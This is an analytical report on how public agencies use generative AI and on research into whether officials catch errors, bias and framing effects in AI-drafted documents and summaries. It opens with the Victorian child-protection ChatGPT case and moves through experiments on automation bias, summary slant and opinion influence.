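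The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, carried out one of the most thorough investigations of AI use inside a single agency. Its report, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), covers the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which has about 7,000 employees.

Around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report was to help the court decide how to protect a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. It stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as one of the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys".

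The worker's manager reviewed and signed off the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak assessment of risk, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check, because an employer cannot see what staff type into their own ChatGPT accounts. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. Colleagues described demonstrations in which the worker typed in clients' names. The use was not recorded, but they said the team had known about the practice for three or four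 months, possibly longer.

The department then tried to find out how far the practice had spread. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found 100 with signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT. The signs included American spelling, ornate language and overly positive descriptions of families. Reviewers sometimes disagreed, because the unit's work had other problems and a bad paragraph could have come from a person. Like any estimate based on wording, the count of 100 may include cases with no AI text and miss others where the AI text read normally.

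Network logs for the whole department show that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website on a work device between July and December 2023. The logs did not record their prompts or ChatGPT's responses. The count includes people who looked once out of curiosity, but not those who used only a phone. It also dates from ChatGPT's first full year, so it is a poor guide to current use.

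In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed those employees and asked for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten people replied, mentioning translation, help with an Outlook macro, study, and writing documents and essays. Nothing in the replies indicated that a colleague had used ChatGPT for a court report.

The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles, on the accuracy and the security of personal information. But its secretary, Peta McCannon, called the case "an isolated incident" and wrote that the use of generative AI was "not prolific". OVIC had found that the department had almost no visibility of how its staff used it. The evidence was one confirmed court report, 100 suspicious cases and nearly 900 visitors whose purposes the department did not know. That was not a good basis for calling the incident isolated, or for claiming that staff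 were using ChatGPT to write court reports across the department.

OVIC ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using web-based AI text tools in their work. The department also had to block 15 named services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, check regularly for new ones, and stop these staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had to have the blocks in place by 5 November 2024, keep them until 5 November 2026, and report to OVIC every six months on how well they worked. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that Georgie Crozier questioned the Minister for Children about the case in the state parliament in October 2024.

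### Why staff under-report

Many of the roughly 890 employees who did not answer the head office email probably just ignored it. Some may also have worried that an honest answer would get them into trouble, for the same reasons that discourage officials from declaring AI use. Apolitical, a site for public servants, describes research on people who use AI covertly because its benefits seem to outweigh the risk of disclosing it.

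Staff may not know the rules well enough to judge that risk. In the New Zealand union survey, 58% of respondents said their employer had not told them what information they must keep out of public AI platforms. Others do not notice that they are using AI. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* quotes Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks Gallup's figures are probably too low because so much business software now has AI built in.

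Some people will exaggerate their use of AI rather than hide it, especially where managers praise staff for using it. Figures for general use could therefore be too high or too low. Figures for unapproved use are more likely to be too low, since few people would invent a breach of their employer's rules.

Researchers who study drug use and prejudice have the same difficulty, and one of their methods would work here. In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Suppose a council randomly splits 2,000 caseworkers into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements:

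- I worked through lunch at least once last month.
- I reused wording from an old letter.
- I visited an applicant at home.
- I attended a training course.

The other group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "I used AI to summarise or draft something for a case and did not note it on the file."

People given four statements report that 1.90 are true on average, and people given five report 2.25. Because the council assigned people to the groups at random, the four harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. Everyone who did what the fifth statement describes adds one to their count, so the difference of 0.35 means that about 35% did it. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, the council can estimate that another 15% do it but won't say so.

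This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error on the 35% is roughly nine points, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. The method also fails if the extra statement changes how people answer the others. An officer for whom all five statements are true would reveal this by answering "five" and may say "four" instead, so the harmless statements should include some that are true of few people.

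The council could also ask about a specific decision by changing the fifth statement to "I used AI on my most recent refusal and did not note it on the file." The result would estimate the share of officers whose latest refusal involved unrecorded AI use, which is much more useful than the share who have ever tried ChatGPT. None of the surveys in the table reports using a list experiment.

### Bans and approved tools

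Employers who want less unrecorded use can forbid AI tools or provide their own. Butler argues, plausibly but without evidence, that outright bans "tend to push the behavior further out of view". A website block works only on the employer's devices and network. If logged visits to ChatGPT fall after a block, staff may have stopped using it or switched to their phones.

Public First provides the closest thing to a comparison. It scored how well public servants' workplaces provided approved tools and support. Among enthusiastic AI users in low-scoring workplaces, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. Public First concludes that poor access leads staff to use AI without approval.

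The result is weaker than it looks, because the score depends partly on whether staff use workplace tools instead of personal logins. The percentages also cover only enthusiasts, and the index gives no matching figures for enthusiasts in well-equipped workplaces.

Another of its findings partly supports restrictions. In the low-scoring workplaces, 33% of people who use AI in their personal lives never use it at work. Caution, lack of interest or the nature of their jobs may explain some of that, but a lack of approved tools seems to keep some people from using AI at work.

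Approved tools, by contrast, can increase AI use faster than they make it visible. Makridis reports that in public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 37% of other employees. Some of this difference may arise because managers are more supportive where AI is already useful. Still, an employer that buys licences and encourages staff to use them should expect more AI text in its files.

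Boston has gone further than most cities in providing AI tools. According to Apolitical, an internal survey found that about six in ten city employees had tried generative AI and one in four used it regularly at work. In response, the city offered its own secure tools to reduce the need for personal accounts. Apolitical does not report whether use of personal accounts fell, and the European interviews suggest that it might not fall much if the official tool is noticeably worse.

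The choice of tool matters less than what a council saves, as a hypothetical example shows. If a council with 1,000 caseworkers bans AI, 200 of them use it on their phones and none of that use reaches the case files. If it approves an assistant, 600 use AI, 100 of them still on their phones. The number with unrecorded use then rises to 600 if the council saves nothing to the case file, but falls to 100 if the approved tool automatically files each request and output with the case.

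For most casework, an approved tool that saves its output to the file is probably better than a ban. A ban makes more sense for a narrow task where one bad paragraph could do serious harm, and OVIC had good reasons to impose one on child protection. OVIC let the department apply to have the restrictions lifted early if it could show that other controls worked.

An employer could test either policy by running the same list experiment before the change and again a year later. Unlike the network logs, the experiment would also cover officers who had switched to using AI on their phones.

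## Whether officials catch the errors in AI drafts

An AI error does no harm if the official who signs the document removes it first, whether or not anyone recorded the use of AI. People who would rely on sign-off are therefore making a factual claim, that a responsible reader will catch most mistakes, as well as a legal one. Experiments can test the factual claim for false statements and missing facts, because the researchers know where the mistakes are.

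Asking people whether they check is less useful. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. The housing officer, who corrected one date, could truthfully have said the same. Kelley and colleagues add that researchers have rarely studied how people check AI output in ordinary use.

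### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a misspelled medicine;
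- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a stomach bug as the explanation for a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 missed any given error, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

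These figures also imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and left the error in. The housing officer likewise corrected the date but missed the arrears. The frequent editing that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found in hospital pilots therefore does not prove that clinicians find the errors.

Nineteen of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, and 90% trusted them. Biro and colleagues suggest that they may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

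Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with officials checking AI-drafted decisions. The physicians' task is a reasonable substitute because it is much like a benefits officer's. Both have a long queue, and both send text they did not write, under their own name, to one person who will act on it.

Checking a housing summary is harder in one important respect. A physician could recognise most of the planted errors from medical training and the patient's message, but the housing manager, whatever her professional knowledge, would have to open the file to learn that this family had a consultant's letter on page 43.

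Other differences make the study harder to apply. No real patient was at risk, so the physicians may have taken less care than usual. A council may have a second person read a refusal before it goes out. Errors in real drafts may be rarer than four in 18, which would leave officials fewer to catch but might also make them less attentive. The study was also small, and because every message came with a draft, it cannot show how many errors the physicians would have made writing the replies themselves.

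### Wrong advice and missing advice

Radiologists had shown a similar weakness before AI-drafted letters became common. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

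*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The proportion of wrong suggestions was far higher than in real clinics, so these figures show that experts can be misled but not how often they are.

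The same review describes a test closer to the case of the missing consultant's letter. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share the readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have looked less carefully where the AI flagged nothing. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes.

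In another experiment, physicians who received the same incorrect advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. This gives some support to the view that checking an AI draft is like checking a junior's. But an office that sees no special danger in AI drafts because managers have always checked their juniors' work may be overestimating how well those checks ever worked.

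### The Los Angeles default judgments

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County provides an unusually good measure of what human reviewers miss without AI. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company claiming the money can ask for a default judgment and win uncontested. The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The case files average 55 pages, almost as long as the housing file.

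Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment:

| What the audit found | Share of cases | What the court should have done |
|---|---|---|
| A major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over | 4% | Refused judgment |
| A request for more than the company's original claim allowed | 10% | Reduced the amount |
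| A lesser error, such as missing proof of the debtor's address | 32% | Required an amendment first |

In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. The court let through other people's mistakes, so these cases are a fair comparison for an official checking a draft.

The audit's findings are also somewhat uncertain. Three law students reviewed each case under guidelines written with the court, and a majority of them decided what counted as a defect. They spent about 14 minutes per case and sometimes disagreed.

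Worledge and colleagues then tested an AI assistant for this work with 66 law students. Every student had 80 minutes of training, a list of the legal requirements and up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Some also had the assistant, which marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the pages.

Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate (about 94%, compared with 88% without it). The assistant helped most when the answer was hard to find in the file. Errors about the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off, for example, fell by 62%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

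The results for serious defects are less clear. In the 11 reviews where a defect should have prevented judgment, unaided students rejected the case eight times and assisted students nine times. The assistant made a larger difference to excessive claims, which students caught 17 times out of 18 with it and 11 times without it. Part of the overall gain came from assisted students rejecting fewer sound cases, which is useful to a court but does not help a debtor when the reviewer misses a defect in the case.

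The two-thirds miss rate among physicians and the 94% accuracy among law students measure different things. Biro and colleagues counted only faulty drafts, while the court study averaged over requirements, most of which the assistant had judged correctly. The court assistant was also a tool that researchers and judges had designed for one task. A housing officer who asks Copilot for a one-page summary is in a position more like the physicians'.

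### What made the court tool easier to check

The links to the file probably helped most. When the assistant said that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, a student could open the page and see the sentence highlighted, which took much less effort than finding the date in 55 pages. Effort also mattered in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which 2,784 people corrected AI errors less often when correcting them took extra work.

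An earlier study that Worledge and colleagues cite compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting, using 206 law students. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. An office that wants to save time and still have its officials read the original evidence might do better to have AI mark the important pages than summarise them.

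Both groups had the checklist and the ten-minute limit, so these cannot explain why assisted students did better. They may explain why even the unaided students rejected most of the seriously defective cases, when the court had rejected none of its six. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. A study that allows ten minutes per case may therefore make human review look better than it is in a busy office.

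Citations cannot show what a summary leaves out. Every sentence in the housing summary could have a correct page number, and the letter on page 43 would still be missing. In the physicians' study, 15 of the 20 sent a reply that did not mention the child's diabetic emergency.

The court assistant could report missing documents because California law lists what the file must contain. The council could write a similar list for medical priority, covering whether the file contains medical evidence, who wrote it and what it recommends. A summary that had to include those details could not silently leave out the consultant. A list works less well for facts that nobody expected to matter, such as a neighbour's statement that the landlord had threatened the family.

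### How many errors survive

Catching errors is only half of the comparison. What matters to applicants is how many errors remain in the letters they receive, and how many there would have been without AI. If each faulty draft contains one error and nobody adds another while editing, the calculation is short:

**surviving error rate = draft error rate × miss rate**

Suppose a council sends 1,000 refusal letters a year. When officers write them unaided and managers check them, 80 go out with an error that matters. Now suppose an AI assistant writes the drafts, 10% of them contain such an error, and officials miss 60% of those errors. Then 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 letters go out with such an error, 20 fewer than before, even though officials miss most of the AI's errors.

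Other invented numbers give different results.

| How the council writes its letters | Faulty drafts | Errors officials miss | Letters sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers write unaided | – | – | 80 |
| AI drafts | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| AI drafts with more errors | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| The same drafts, with links to the file | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| A much better AI tool, but less careful officials | 20 | 90% | 18 |

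The break-even miss rate is the unaided error rate divided by the draft error rate. With 80 wrong letters unaided and 100 faulty AI drafts, the council sends fewer wrong letters using AI as long as officials miss fewer than 80% of the errors. With 200 faulty drafts, they must miss fewer than 40%. If officials missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians did, AI drafts would reduce the number of wrong letters only if fewer than 12% of the drafts were faulty.

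The last row has the fewest wrong letters, but officials there catch only two of the 20 errors, so almost all the quality comes from the tool. That should worry people who rely on sign-off. If a software update pushed the draft error rate back up to 10% and officials still missed 90% of errors, 90 wrong letters would go out, more than when officers wrote unaided, and the signatures would look no different.

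Few offices know either rate, and planners' guesses may be too optimistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review, whereas the physicians corrected about a third. The 80% figure may still be realistic for food benefits, because the AI in the simulation flags possible errors, so the reviewer knows where to look. A housing officer reading a fluent summary does not get that help. The simulation also assumes that AI cannot detect income an applicant never disclosed, since the file would probably contain no sign of it.

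The unaided rate can change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared the periods before and after over a few months, so other changes might explain the fall. Still, a council should measure its officers' unaided error rate before it gives everyone an assistant, because the comparison may be harder to make later.

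### Responsibility and training

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether people check more carefully when they know they will answer for the result, as supporters of sign-off would expect. In an online simulation, 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice on each and could then change their diagnoses. The final accuracy of a group told that they were fully responsible for the diagnosis was 59.6%, compared with 59.2% in a group that was not told this.

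Each group had only 24 physicians, so the true difference could be around nine percentage points in either direction. A statement on a screen is also a weak substitute for a real complaint or lawsuit, and physicians in the comparison group may have felt responsible anyway. The result does not support the idea that reminding people of their accountability is enough, but it also does not show that accountability is useless.

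Sharing the responsibility may be worse. Physicians told that they and the AI's developers were equally responsible scored 49.6%, although that drop could be due to chance. Physicians in the best group, which scored 71.7%, were reminded of their responsibility when their own diagnosis differed from the AI's. They were also more willing than the comparison group to revise a diagnosis, so they may have benefited partly from accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice.

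Training is the other remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT on the test cases. Physicians who received advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, though it may have reduced their effect, which the trial could not measure without an untrained group.

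### Making people give reasons

A more promising remedy is to make people explain why they accept what the AI wrote. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in a randomised trial in a university data science course (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another also had to write a brief reason each time.

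Students who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Requiring reasons did not simply make students suspicious of every suggestion, since those who gave reasons accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81% for those who only clicked.

Making a separate choice about each suggestion did not seem to help by itself. About 31% of the students who only had to click for each suggestion accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept everything at once. Adding an "I have verified this" box beside each paragraph would therefore probably do little to help officials catch errors.

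Many of the written reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". One suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 rejected it only because it did not fit their argument, so they would presumably have accepted a fabrication that did fit.

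Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a normal assistant would produce, so the acceptance rates do not show how people would ordinarily behave. Among students who did not accept everything, writing reasons raised the median decision time from two minutes to five, and the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

A housing officer could easily meet such a requirement without checking anything. If asked to justify the line about arrears, she might write "relevant to eligibility", which is true but does not help. Asking her for the page number of the latest rent balance should work better, because she would have to open the rent account and would probably see that the debt was gone. Tao and colleagues did not test a requirement to give page numbers.

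*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of question on 214 people doing office writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. The AI showed its plan and a draft, and three of the five tasks contained a planted flaw. Asking people to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. But participants thought it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step failed or changed. Staff feedback is therefore a poor way to choose a safeguard, just as the physicians' good opinion of their drafts was a poor guide to how many errors they had missed.

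### Deciding before seeing the AI text

Officials could also form their own view before reading what the AI has written. An official who already has a view can notice when the AI's text disagrees with it, whereas the housing manager had nothing to compare the summary with. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews swayed shoppers most when they saw it before the reviews.

Confidence in that first view also seems to matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found in a small exploratory analysis that people whose answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Confidence would therefore make an official who has read the file properly less likely to accept an AI error, but it would also make an official who is wrong more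 likely to ignore a correct summary.

The best direct test found that accuracy differed little whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians diagnose cases either before or after an AI system gave its opinion. In both versions, the system then set out where the two opinions agreed and differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. The trial measured only overall accuracy, so one order could still be better for catching AI errors.

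The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a sample of 58 cases from the trial. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI answered second, compared with only 3% when it answered first. An official who wants an independent check should therefore leave her own view out of the request.

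In casework, the main obstacle to deciding first is time. If the housing manager reads all 60 pages and reaches a view before opening the summary, the summary saves her very little work. A quicker approach would be to check the source only for the ground of refusal. She was about to refuse medical priority, so before signing she would search the file for medical evidence. That would take a few minutes, and she would find the consultant's letter even though the summary gave her no reason to look for it.

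## Whether an accurate draft or summary can still change a decision

Suppose the housing officer checks every figure in the one-page summary and corrects the arrears. Every sentence is now true, but the manager may still refuse a family she would have accepted after reading all 60 pages. An assistant could write either of these from the same file:

- Summary A: "The family fell into rent arrears, which it has since cleared. It has written to the landlord about damp for a year. The applicant reports that her daughter has asthma."
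- Summary B: "A hospital consultant links the daughter's asthma to damp in the flat. The family has written to the landlord about the damp for a year. It has no rent arrears."

A fact-checker would find no errors in either summary. Summary A leaves out the consultant, opens with a debt that no longer exists, and uses the word "reports", which can make the claim sound doubtful. If the assistant adds "Options: refuse, or place on the general waiting list", the manager has to think of the medical priority option herself. Once a draft refusal is on her screen, she also has to ask for a new letter if she changes her mind.

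A framing effect occurs when describing the same choice in different words leads to a different decision. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI models are prone to it too. The study gave six models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, and let them read extra details first. The wording still clearly swayed the models in 10 of 18 combinations of model and amount of detail, and six more were inconclusive. An officer who asks an assistant for reasons to refuse may therefore get a different assessment from one who asks for reasons to accept, even if both upload the same file.

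### Tone and order in summaries

Summaries often change the tone of the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

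Complete reversals were rare. Depending on the model, 1.4% to 2.2% of the product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change for reviews was from positive to neutral.

The researchers also split each original into thirds and measured which part the summary resembled most. In 5.94% of cases, it was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Some of this may be sensible, because people often put their main point first. But case files aren't ordered by importance, and the consultant's letter is on page 43 only because somebody scanned it late. Summarising each third separately, with equal space, and joining the results was one of the more effective remedies in the study. The models were small or already dated, and none of the texts was longer than about 3,000 words, so these percentages may not apply to a current assistant reading 60 pages.

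The lead researcher and her colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects what people choose. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points.

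This result is limited evidence about accurate summaries. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme examples, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive. A summary that turns a complaint into praise is hardly accurate, even if each sentence has some basis in the review. The experiment shows that a large change in tone can change a choice, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary summary affects one.

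The shopping experiment in *First Impressions*, with 278 people, also found that negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Reading the original reviews could shift the views of people who had started with the AI summary, but the summary could not shift those who had read the reviews first. So the housing manager might still change her mind if she opens the file after reading the summary. But participants often underestimated how much the AI summary had influenced them, so she may see no reason to open it.

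### Care records for men and women

The evidence closest to official casework comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers at a London local authority, and used an AI model to make a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the facts in each pair were identical, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model that wrote them.

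Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record was presented as a woman's, Gemma's summary described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

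Differences this large were not typical. Gemma used only roughly 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, so many pairs must have been much alike. But even a few summaries like the 84-year-old woman's could matter a great deal to the people they describe.

The gap came mostly from details about women that Gemma left out or blurred, not from invented facts. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the originals and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. In one example, a man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman said "health complications". That phrase is accurate, so a social worker checking the woman's summary line by line would probably have approved it.

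The study shows that a model can describe the same needs as more or less serious depending on a detail that should not matter. It does not show that any woman received less care. Rickman did not ask social workers to make decisions from the summaries, and in practice social workers would usually also meet the person. Rickman argues that the differences could affect who gets help and how quickly, which is plausible but untested.

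The result also does not apply to AI summaries in general. The two newer models date from 2024, and the records were no longer than 500 words. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from the contrast with Llama 3 that the bias came from one model's training choices and is not inherent in the technology. A council that chose its assistant on price would not know whether the assistant had this bias.

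### Right answers that people abandon

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, August 2026) measured decisions directly in an experiment with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI analysis of each question, and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

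On average across the eight models tested, participants changed 2.81% of responses from right to wrong. The AI's answer was wrong 35% of the time, so some of these participants were following bad advice. But when both the participant and the AI had the right answer, the participant still switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% when the AI was wrong.

One participant correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax who reported good hearing, but changed the answer after the AI's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. Mentioning this possible harm made it seem more important than it was. A housing summary could have the same effect by adding, accurately, that a family with past arrears may fall into arrears again.

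The 5.6% probably overestimates the effect of accurate text. Everyone saw an AI analysis, so there was no comparison group to measure how many people would have changed their answers after a second look at the question alone. An analysis that reached the right answer could also contain a false sentence. Many more people moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so an agency with these results would have good reason to keep the tool, although some individuals would have done better without it.

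### Drafts that change the writer's position

AI assistance can also change what people argue. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and offered the other 55 an assistant. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the assistant than among those who wrote without AI.

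The 68.9% figure is a relative increase. If 30% of the essays written without AI had taken no side, the share would rise to about 51%. Participants in the second group chose how much to use the assistant, so the comparison wasn't randomised. About half used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without it. People with no strong view about money may have been the most willing to let AI write the essay. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was.

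Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked only to correct the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the comparison. Officials who ask for a grammar check have little reason to reread their own conclusion, and the diaries from the British business department suggest that such requests are common.

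The third part of the study compared about 9,000 real peer reviews that a detection tool had classified as AI-written with the same number of human-written reviews of the same papers, all for a leading AI conference. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, a gap of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point". The AI-written reviews also commented on reproducibility more than twice as often and focused less on clarity. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, so the assistant may not have caused the higher scores. But an official who asks an assistant for a draft assessment may similarly adopt its choice of criteria without noticing that she would have chosen others.

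A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that an assistant's slant can pass to its users. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students had no AI assistance, some had a neutral assistant, and others had one with hidden instructions to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

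Students with the biased assistant recommended a stereotyped job 71.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% without AI and 39.0% with the neutral assistant. The last two figures are too close to show that a neutral assistant reduces stereotyping. The biased assistant mostly affected plans for women, 70% of whom got a stereotypically female job, compared with 15% with the neutral assistant. All the students wrote the final text themselves, and the assistant influenced them largely through the options it offered, much as a briefing with two options steers a minister away from a third.

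### Whether writers notice

None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They also rated their assistant's influence on them slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant rated theirs.

Experiments with slanted autocomplete had similar results. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a model the researchers had instructed to argue one side. These participants were about twice as likely as people without suggestions to argue that side in any given sentence. Only 11.5% of their sentences came entirely from the model, and even those who spent four to six minutes writing moved towards that side.

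Their opinions changed as well. Afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of people who agreed with the suggestions noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An official who already leans towards refusal would therefore be least likely to notice a slant in that direction.

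Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models and other topics. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw slanted AI suggestions moved nearly half a point towards the position argued in them, on a five-point scale. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, whose essays therefore contained no AI text to log or label. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

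In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position. Telling people about the slant, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference, and Scientific American quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, as saying that "nothing helped".

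Warnings may work better where people can check the AI against something in front of them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warning people reduced how much they adopted an AI's bias when classifying tissue samples. A warning could therefore help a manager more if they have the consultant's letter to check the summary against.

The student and autocomplete experiments used assistants that were deliberately slanted, more strongly than an ordinary office tool is likely to be, and most participants were writing opinions rather than weighing evidence. The effects in a housing office could be much smaller. Staff there would probably also fail to notice a slant, because a weaker one should be even harder to notice.

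### The case for testing the process

Supporters of testing want institutions to compare their own decisions made with and without AI text, as these experiments did. The housing file contains only one decision, so even a complete log and an honest declaration cannot show what the manager would have decided from the full file or from a page the officer had written herself.

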